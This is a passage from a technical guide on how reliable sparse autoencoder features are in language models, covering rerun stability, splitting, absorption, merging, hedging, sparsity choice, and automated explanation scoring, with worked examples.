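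Some of these orphans had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, yet its cosine similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

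Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. In the 2025 position paper that preceded it, Song and colleagues argued that researchers should routinely measure consistency instead of accepting instability as inevitable. They reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M. This is compatible with the 30% from Llama because PW-MCC is an average cosine rather than a share of features. The model also had a fiftieth of the parameters, the dictionary was an eighth the size, and they had chosen the training settings that maximised PW-MCC. Matched features with high cosines also had similar meanings. When a judge model rated the similarity of the two features' written explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs below 0.12 averaged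 1.7, though each average rests on only 20 pairs.

Longer training raises consistency up to a point. In all seven SAE designs that Song and colleagues tested, PW-MCC rose steadily during training. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

The design of the SAE matters as well. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2, calling a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of reruns and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%:

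| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels at once. The more stable designs tend to reconstruct activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones at similar sparsity, but Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK more stable than all the other designs they tested. Song and colleagues averaged over every feature, and their ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active features that barely matched between runs, which may explain part of the disagreement.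 Differences in tuning may explain the rest, so a design's reputation for stability does not replace testing the particular dictionary.

An engineer who has already trained several SAEs can also combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It contained far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and explained about as much variance. But it scored slightly lower on two benchmarks of how selectively ablation removes a concept (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). So a more stable dictionary isn't always better for interventions, although Jedryszek and Crook found that their weight penalty improved both stability and steering.

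### Which features fail to come back

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens for each. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. Comparing one SAE with the other 95 gives a reappearance rate for each of its features, which is a much finer measure than the yes-or-no result of a single rerun.

Many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none, so the mean rate of about 0.75 describes few individual features well. This split is encouraging for screening candidates, since most of the clearly bad features have much lower reappearance rates than the good ones.

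Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were rarer, with a mean density of 0.18% compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Song and colleagues found a similar trend on Pythia-160M, where matched features had a mean cosine of 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent. But density is a poor guide to whether a particular feature is stable. Both of Gerasimov and colleagues' averages are well within the range that a density screen would accept, and when Lim and colleagues used frequency alone to separate stable from unstable features, the AUC was only 0.61.

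Stable and unstable features differed more clearly in their explanations. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "wr", and a typical stable one to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. Engineers should therefore be more suspicious of a candidate feature whose explanation is about letters or capitalisation, even before retraining.

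To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction. In one condition they removed stable features, and in the other they removed four times as many unstable ones, which more than compensated for the difference in density (4 × 0.18% is 0.72%). Explained variance still fell only slightly when they removed unstable features, and much further when they removed stable ones. Feeding the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2 gave the same pattern for its next-token predictions. The comparison doesn't control for the size of the activations, and stable features more often have very large values, which may explain part of the gap.

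Ablating a single unstable feature is therefore unlikely to have much effect. The experiment is weaker evidence about steering, because an engineer can add a feature's direction at any strength, however small the feature's normal values are.

### How two seeds can divide one plane differently

A feature can fail to reappear even though both dictionaries have captured the same part of the activations. Suppose this part is a plane. The first seed covers it with three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

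a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The second seed also learns three features, but turned by 60 degrees:

b₁ = (0.5, 0.87), b₂ = (−1, 0), b₃ = (0.5, −0.87)

Each dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane perfectly with at most two active features. The point (1, 0) is a₁ in the first dictionary and b₁ + b₃ in the second. The point (0.5, 0.87) is a₁ + a₂ in the first and b₁ in the second. Even the closest features across the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of them count as having reappeared, a problem researchers call basis ambiguity.

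The ambiguity changes what an intervention does. Ablating a₁ at the point (1, 0) leaves nothing in the plane. Ablating b₁ at the same point leaves b₃, which has the same length as the original vector but points 60 degrees away from it. An engineer using the second dictionary would therefore rotate the signal while believing they had removed part of it. Removing everything in the plane gives the same result with both dictionaries, so the plane is a better target than any of the six features.

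PW-MCC ignores signs, so it gives the two dictionaries in this example a perfect score of 1, even though each b is the exact negative of one of the a's. Steering with a₁ and its supposed match b₂ would push the model in opposite directions, so the signed cosine is the right measure for interventions.

If the activations clustered along a₁, a₂ and a₃, the first dictionary would need only one active feature per point, so a sparsity constraint could favour it. If they were spread evenly around the plane, there would be no reason to prefer either dictionary. Song and colleagues use a theorem that gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique. Roughly, every activation must be an exact combination of k directions, the data must cover enough different combinations, and no two combinations of k directions may give the same vector. The plane breaks the last condition for k = 2, because a₁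 + a₂ = −a₃. Nobody can verify the conditions on the data for a real language model, so the theorem explains how stability is possible but does not guarantee it.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even when data vary only along one direction v, infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these SAEs can have almost perpendicular features. For example, if u is a direction perpendicular to v, the features 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u add up to v because their u components cancel. An SAE trained with another seed could replace u with a direction perpendicular to both u and v, and its features would then have a cosine of only 0.25 with the first pair.

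This may be one reason why an L1 penalty makes SAEs more stable. The penalty is one unit for representing v directly and two for using the pair. A TopK SAE doesn't penalize large values. It only limits the number of active features to k, and each of those k places matters less as k grows. That would fit the rise in instability with k, from 5.3% of features at k = 32 to 11.8% at k = 80 in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments.

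It is less clear how much of the instability in real dictionaries comes from basis ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues first tested the idea on synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 true features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but the 20 in only about a quarter of runs.

In GPT-2, the unstable features of different seeds occupied similar subspaces. The main directions of one seed's unstable features described another seed's unstable features nearly as well as its own. But some overlap is expected by chance because these subspaces are large. The unstable features effectively spread over about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones, and even a random 450-dimensional subspace captures 59% of a typical vector's squared length. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained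 to recognise unstable features by their decoder directions in one dictionary, which did nearly as well on another. Different seeds therefore seem to have their unstable features in the same region. This supports basis ambiguity as a common cause, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

A feature can also fail to reappear because the dictionary is too large. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 true ones, the learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several learned features could represent the same true one, and different seeds paired them differently. Low seed stability is therefore a reason to look for near-duplicates or a shared subspace before rejecting a candidate.

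### What random directions would score

Even unrelated dictionaries have a mean max cosine above zero, because each feature gets to choose the best of thousands of partners. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, and the largest of m such cosines is roughly

√(2 ln m / d)

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.16, which is slightly too high. A more careful calculation gives about 0.15 if opposite directions count as matches. A mean max cosine of 0.2 would therefore be close to chance, though it might look like weak agreement.

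The random baseline depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated it for several models, and the results matched simulations to within 0.03%. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, trained to do arithmetic, TopK dictionaries reached a mean max cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the 0.30 expected by chance. That baseline is twice as high as in GPT-2. The same score is therefore better evidence in a wide model than in a narrow one.

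Chance matches are less of a worry for individual features. In 768 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions will effectively never reach it. Lim and colleagues confirmed this with a stricter control, randomly rotating one of two real dictionaries before matching them. The rotation preserved the angles between features within that dictionary, but no feature had a match at 0.7.

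Rotation also destroys any tendency of both dictionaries to favour the same broad region of the activation space, so it can't show how much that tendency contributes. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a control that preserves this tendency by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable there, even though many still had high explanation scores. A trained model's stable features therefore depend partly on what the model has learned, not just on the SAE's architecture and the text.

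### Good reconstruction comes first

Reconstruction loss, which most people watch during training, is a poor indicator of whether the features have settled. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when computation is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions is still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement in activations and in function lagged behind. In Liu's arithmetic model, reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

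*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, reconstruction was close to the reference's at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features met the strict criterion for being shared with the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both were trained from the same initial weights. If they were, dictionaries trained from different seeds would probably share even fewer features.

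A looser criterion, requiring only that encoder and decoder matching pick the same partner, would have hidden the problem, because they already did so for 67% of features at 5 million tokens. Such agreement only means that no better partner was available. In one such pair from a ReLU dictionary, with cosines of around 0.5, one feature was for medical terms and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

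High similarity early in training can also be misleading. When Liu resampled dead features, mean max cosine similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level seen without resampling. The jump probably occurred because resampling directed the new features in both runs toward the same badly reconstructed activations. An engineer should therefore compare dictionaries at the end of training, well after any resampling.

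### How many reruns are enough

A handful of reruns says surprisingly little about a feature's true reappearance rate. If the rate is p and the reruns are independent, the probability of n matches in n reruns is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a lower bound on p with 95% confidence:

p > 0.05^(1/n)

| Matches | Lower bound on the rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2 of 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
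| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

Five matches in five reruns are compatible with a feature that nearly half of all seeds would miss. Raising the lower bound on the match rate to 0.95 takes 59 matches in 59 reruns, or 92 in 93 if one fails. At Korznikov and colleagues' 12 GPU-hours per SAE, 59 reruns would take one GPU about a month.

Weeding out bad features takes far fewer reruns than confirming good ones. A feature with a match rate of 0.05 has a one in 8,000 chance of matching in all of three reruns. In a dictionary like Gerasimov and colleagues', with about 1,600 unstable features, three reruns would be expected to let through fewer than one of them. Features with intermediate rates are harder to screen out, since one with a rate of 0.5 still passes three reruns one time in eight. Three reruns are a sensible minimum for screening, but more are worthwhile if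 an argument depends on the feature being close to universal.

According to Song and colleagues, two or three runs are enough for a steady estimate of a dictionary's average PW-MCC. Pooling thousands of features steadies the average, but it doesn't make the estimate for any one feature more precise.

All these bounds apply only to changes of seed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all fed the data to every run in the same order, which probably makes matches easier to find. An engineer who retrains anyway can also shuffle the data differently each time, which takes no extra compute. A feature that reappears despite a new seed and a new data order has passed a harder test, but if it doesn't reappear, either change may be the reason.

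### When there is only one public dictionary

Many engineers work with a dictionary that someone else trained once and released. If the training code and settings are public, retraining it three times is still the best option, which takes about a day and a half on one GPU for a two-billion-parameter model.

If retraining isn't feasible, Lim and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They predict a feature's stability from six statistics of a single dictionary, including activation density, mean activation when active, and how much the reconstruction worsens without the feature. On Pythia-70M, the prediction had an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, a feature's mean cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUC of 0.82. Computing it requires only the decoder directions.

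Features in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse. One possible reason is that important concepts attract several features in every run. But by Duan's approximation, steering a feature with many close neighbours should also cause more side effects, so a crowded feature may be real and still be hard to change in isolation.

Someone has to train the predictor on a model with several SAE runs before applying it elsewhere. It transferred well from Pythia-70M to larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 its AUC was 0.77 after rescaling the statistics to the new model and 0.41, worse than chance, without rescaling. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK dictionaries, each at one middle layer, and left out features that matched in some reruns but not in others, which are the hardest to classify. The predictor is good enough for choosing which candidates to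 examine first, but too weak to replace a rerun for a feature that will be used.

Comparing the dictionary with others from the same public collection can give false reassurance, because they may all have started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that this is true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection for the Gemma 2 models. Two of its dictionaries may agree on a feature partly because they began with similar weights, so comparing them doesn't replace repeating the training with a different seed.

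## Checking the feature against dictionaries of other sizes, designs and training data

A seed test leaves the dictionary's size, sparsity level, design and training text unchanged. If one of these settings tends to produce a distorted feature, the distortion can recur across seeds and make the feature look stable.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found a match for 94% of features when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. But 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary (43%) had no match in a dictionary of 768. Much of this is because the smaller dictionary has too few features to match each of the 1,536 with a different one. A feature is more troubling when its counterpart is active on different text or points in a partly different direction.

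### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of a smaller dictionary's single broad one. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters in a larger dictionary.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split as a case where narrow features together activate on about the same inputs as a broad one, with little overlap between them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in a Gemma Scope dictionary in *A is for Absorption*. One feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Both features are easy to understand, but ablating only the lowercase one would leave half the concept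 in place. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a test that scores features one at a time also gives each part a diluted score.

Splitting is not evidence that the model lacks the broad concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that accurate reconstruction also requires splitting when a concept occupies more dimensions than the number of features that may be active for it at once. For example, a concept that varies around a circle needs many separate directions if only one feature may be active at a time.

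### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature still exists and fits its label, but does not activate on some cases the label covers. Feature 6510 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 looks like a "starts with S" feature, and has an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier for that property. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of activations that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that activate the feature.) Yet Chanin and colleagues found that it does not activate on the word "short", which the model can spell. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

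Training favours this because it allows the same activation to be reconstructed with fewer active features. Let (1, 0) stand for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for everything else about "short", so that the activation on this word is (1, 1). With a separate feature for each part, two features are active and the L1 penalty is 2. If the "short" feature instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41, it reconstructs the activation perfectly on its own, and the penalty falls to 1.41. In a TopK dictionary, this frees one of the k places for another feature. The same reduction is possible whenever one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with an initial S.

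Chanin and colleagues checked that feature 1085 carries the information about the first letter. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the model's activations to recognise words starting with S. Feature 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its value on "short" was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the feature before ablating it.

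The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. A token counted as absorbed only if none of the main features for the letter activated and a single other feature had a much larger effect than the rest, so the measure probably misses some cases. Absorption still appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Spelling is a convenient test because the right answer is always known, but the rate for a concept like deception could be quite different.

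*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, on the benchmark SAEBench, increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and explanation scores in every design but worsened absorption in all but Matryoshka.

### Merging

Large dictionaries can also combine concepts that should have separate features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, so that a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each combination. Only one feature is then active per object, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but the features can't be used to change the colour without changing the shape.

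Real features can also merge meanings. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) reports a GPT-2 feature that combined two senses of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too". A dictionary with a different training objective had a separate feature for each sense. The merged feature had an explanation score of 0.73, while the separate ones scored 0.68 and 0.17. A good explanation score therefore doesn't rule out a merge, since "the word *too*" accurately describes where the merged feature is active.

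Merging in a dictionary that is too small has a different cause. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this kind of merging hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Suppose that 30% of tokens contain only a general concept, with activation (1, 0), and another 10% also contain a specific one, with activation (1, 1). The dictionary has a single feature, whose value is the projection of the activation onto the feature's direction. If the feature points along (1, 0), the average squared error is 0.100. Turning it to (0.96, 0.29) lowers the error to 0.070, so training produces a feature for the general concept with some of the specific one mixed in. If the two concepts are negatively correlated, the feature includes a negative amount of the specific one instead.

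One study looked for hedging in real dictionaries by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training, and measuring how far the old directions moved along the new ones. In one case, the new feature responded to CSS style files in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link such files. Hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

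Hedging gets worse as dictionaries shrink, while absorption gets worse as they grow, so no size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training a small inner part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, but this increases hedging in that part. *Feature Hedging* reports that giving the inner parts less weight in training improved several benchmark scores, though both problems remained.

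### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues studied eight GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope to find out whether larger dictionaries add information or just divide the same information more finely. Their method, called stitching, inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the feature was missing from the smaller dictionary. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, which is now included twice.

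The 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for "make sure", and no feature in the 768-feature dictionary had a cosine similarity to it above about 0.3. Adding all of the larger dictionary's unmatched features to the smaller dictionary cut the smaller one's reconstruction error by almost 10%. Some of the larger dictionary's other features each resembled several features in the smaller one, as a "blue square" feature would resemble separate features for "blue" and "square".

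To break down features that combine several simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single SAE size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that people should choose the size that suits their task.

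There is strong evidence that small dictionaries miss things, but weaker evidence that features in large ones are compounds. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving nearly half of what distinguishes these features unexplained by the proposed parts. In another test, a judge model given explanations of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random features, so matching the general topic would often have been enough.

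Levinson replies that the training objective partly causes compounds. He trained a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalised any direction that the meta-SAE could rebuild easily. Average explanation scores rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the score improved for only 51.6% of matched features. Correlations between features' activity were 7.5% lower than in one ordinary dictionary, but would be only about 2% lower than the average for four other ordinary dictionaries. The penalty helps a little but doesn't settle which dictionary size to use. Levinson also accepts that an Einstein feature may be worth having. Whether to steer with it depends on whether the engineer also wants the German and physics components.

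### The wrong sparsity level

A poorly chosen L0, the average number of features active per token, can corrupt an SAE's features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong*. They built artificial activations from five known concepts, with two active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, four of its features each picked up part of the fifth concept, which was correlated with theirs. Comparing SAEs trained from different random seeds would probably miss this error, because training moves toward the mixed features even when it starts from the correct ones.

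Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem either. In a larger artificial example, about 11 of 50 concepts were active on each input. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and an SAE with the correct directions had 4.88, so choosing the one with the lower error would have meant keeping the wrong SAE.

Allowing too many active features can also make a dictionary miss true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 true features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

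The right L0 for a real model is hard to determine. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 in dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. As L0 fell below about 200, decoder directions quickly became more similar to one another, a sign of mixing. Classifiers built on a few features also worked best near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. But *A is for Absorption* found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 between 25 and 100, so the best L0 may depend on the concept. An L0 of 10 is probably too low for these models, but it is unclear from this evidence whether 80 or 200 is better.

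Mixing matters for steering because the engineer adds the whole direction. A feature for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together, and that negative amount may not correspond to anything the model represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

### Training text and design

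The choice of training text can change a dictionary more than any other setting. GPT-2 dictionaries of 12,288 features that differ only in seed share about 55% of their features. A dictionary trained on web pages shares about 15% with one trained on simple children's stories, and even dictionaries trained on two broad collections, the Pile and RedPajama, share only 29%. Dictionaries trained on the same web text with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU share 54 to 60%, about the same as those that differ only in seed. Dictionaries with 16 and 64 active features share 43%. These are single comparisons on a small model, so only the large differences are informative.

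A feature that appears only in a dictionary trained on chatbot conversations isn't necessarily an artefact, because web text may contain too few examples for an SAE to learn it. But if the concept is common in both datasets and only one dictionary has the feature, there is more reason to doubt the feature.

### Hidden mixtures and duplicates

Features within one dictionary are not equally trustworthy. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 dictionaries and over 28,000 features. They argue that features should be "atomic interpretable units" that match concepts one to one. In dictionaries with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation, so they ranked features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation on a token.

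For each feature, a judge model read the written explanation and tried to put three text examples in order of activation. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The difference was larger in BatchTopK dictionaries, at 5.9 percentage points, and absent in JumpReLU and Gated ones. Overall, it is too small to count against any particular feature, but a dictionary's average score slightly overstates how well the judge does on the most dominant features. Dominance is based on activation, so it doesn't show how much a feature affects the output.

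Dominant features also tended to have more near-copies, meaning other features whose decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7 with theirs. The most dominant quarter had 1.64 times the average number. Some of these copies are active in different places, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together, so their top examples look unrelated. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and when Zhang and Wang added each direction to the same 18 prompts, the effects on the output were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.94. Steering with either feature therefore has much the same effect, but if only one is ablated, the other can still write a similar signal elsewhere.

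### Comparing one feature with a group

1. Choose dictionaries for the same model and layer, and change one setting at a time. A reasonable set has one dictionary about a quarter of the size, one about four times as large, one with at least twice the L0, one of another design and one trained on text like the intended use.
2. Run all of them on the same text, including examples that someone has labelled for the concept without looking at the feature.
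3. List the features in the other dictionary whose decoder directions are close to the candidate's. Leask and colleagues used a cosine of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so the cutoff needs adjusting to the model.
4. Add any feature that is strongly active on labelled examples where the rest of the group is silent. An absorbing feature like 1085 can easily fall below a cosine cutoff.
5. Train a classifier on the best feature, then the best two, and so on. Chanin and colleagues counted an extra feature as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) also requires an F1 above 0.4 before treating a feature as representing the concept at all.
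6. Read the tokens on which the candidate and the group disagree, in both directions.

The last step separates a harmless split from a change of meaning. Suppose a candidate is active on 1,000 tokens of legal language. The split is harmless if a larger dictionary has features for contracts, rulings and statutes that are active on 400, 350 and 240 of these tokens, with no overlap, and the 10 missed tokens have nothing in common. If the three features instead missed 80 tokens, and 70 of those were the word "plaintiff", the likely explanation would be absorption. In that case the gap is in the larger dictionary, so the candidate may still be the better choice. Gaps in the candidate show up on tokens where its counterparts are active and it is not.

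| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several features divide the candidate's tokens between them | Splitting | Keep the candidate, or edit the whole group |
| The candidate is silent on particular words that fit its label | Absorption | Find the absorbing features, or try a smaller dictionary |
| The candidate covers the tokens of two unrelated features | Merging | Use the separate features |
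| The tokens agree, but the directions differ | Hedging or a wrong L0 | Compare the effects of both directions before steering |
| The directions agree, but the tokens differ | Sharding | Ablate the features together |

### What absorption does to an ablation or an alarm

Because of absorption, the "starts with S" feature is already at zero on "short". Ablating it leaves the activation in the two-number example at (1, 1), and the model can still use the first letter. Ablating the "short" feature gives (0, 0), which removes the first letter along with everything else about the word. Neither ablation removes only the first letter. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that information can be present even when its feature is inactive.

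Clamping a feature overshoots on words where another feature has absorbed its role. Suppose the "starts with S" feature has a value of 1 on ordinary S words and an engineer clamps it to 3. On those words, the edit adds 2, for a total of 3. On "short", the feature starts at 0 and the absorbing feature already supplies 1, so the edit adds 3, for a total of 4.

The problem is worse for an alarm, because its misses are systematic. If a "deception" feature were inactive on some common kind of deception that had its own feature, the alarm could miss that kind every time. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the feature's value would be zero. The feature's top examples wouldn't reveal the gap either, because they come only from text on which it is active. To find the gap, an engineer needs labelled examples of the behaviour that were chosen without using the feature. The engineer can also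 use those examples to train a linear probe on the raw activations. In the first-letter experiments, no dictionary's features matched the probes.

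## Scoring the written explanation and checking the score against random controls

Engineers usually find a candidate feature by searching for its label. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. In automated interpretability, one language model (the explainer) writes an explanation of each feature, and another (the judge) uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. The explanation score measures how accurate these predictions are.

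A high score is evidence that the explanation fits the text that activates the feature. But the score depends only on activation values, so it doesn't test the decoder direction that steering uses.

### From activating text to a score

1. Run the model and the SAE over a large body of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show the explainer some of these passages, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
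3. Give the description to the judge, along with new passages, only some of which activate the feature.
4. Compare the judge's predictions with the recorded activations.

Korznikov and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o-mini write an explanation of a feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second GPT-4o-mini then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active in each of 100 passages. The feature was active at varying strengths in 50 of them and inactive in the other 50, which were chosen at random. The score was the share of passages the second model judged correctly.

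There are three common ways to score the predictions:

- **Simulation:** the judge predicts the activation value of every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.
- **Detection:** the judge decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- **Fuzzing:** the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In active passages the marks are on active tokens, and in inactive passages they are on other tokens.

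Studies report detection and fuzzing scores as accuracy or AUC, where chance is 0.5. Chance is 0 for simulation, so a score of 0.6 is respectable for simulation but poor for detection. Simulation is the most detailed test and takes the most compute. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used scoring pipeline, recommends detection partly because smaller and faster models can do it reliably.

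### A detection score on ten snippets

Suppose a feature responds to decisions by any kind of authority, but most strongly to those of courts. An explainer that sees only the strongest examples calls it "court rulings". The judge then gets ten snippets:

| Snippet | Activation | Judge's answer | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Supreme Court overturned the verdict | 9.1 | active | yes |
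| The judge dismissed the appeal | 7.4 | active | yes |
| The tribunal found in her favour | 5.2 | active | yes |
| The referee disallowed the goal | 2.9 | inactive | no |
| The committee rejected his application | 0.9 | inactive | no |
| Simmer the sauce for ten minutes | 0 | inactive | yes |
| The bridge opened to traffic in May | 0 | inactive | yes |
| Her flight lands at noon | 0 | inactive | yes |
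| The battery lasts two days | 0 | inactive | yes |
| He painted the fence green | 0 | inactive | yes |

The score is 0.8, even though the label is too narrow and the judge missed both weaker activations. An engineer who ablated this feature to suppress talk of court rulings would also change how the model processes sentences about referees and committees.

The score also depends on how the test samples active passages. The five in the table are spread evenly over the range of activation values, but weak activations may be far more common than strong ones. If 900 of every 1,000 active passages were like the last two, the explanation would fit only 10% of them. A test that sampled active passages at random would give an expected score of 0.55 (the average of 10% and 100%), barely above chance. A test that used only the strongest passages would give 1.0. EleutherAI draws active examples from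 the deciles of a feature's activation values, so the strongest tenth can't dominate the score.

The inactive snippets in the table are too easy. None of them is about law, so the broader explanation "anything about law" would also have scored 0.8. A near miss like "Her lawyer rents an office downtown" would distinguish the two explanations, but random text rarely contains one. Engineers who want to know where a concept ends have to find or write near misses themselves.

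Running the test in reverse can also catch an explanation that is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write text that fits an explanation, then checks whether the text activates the feature. One feature of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had the explanation "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". Text about an HTML template fitted this explanation but produced zero activation. Text based on a narrower explanation, about the core library of the Dart programming language, produced an activation of 135.5, well above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.6.

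### The explainer, the text and the draw

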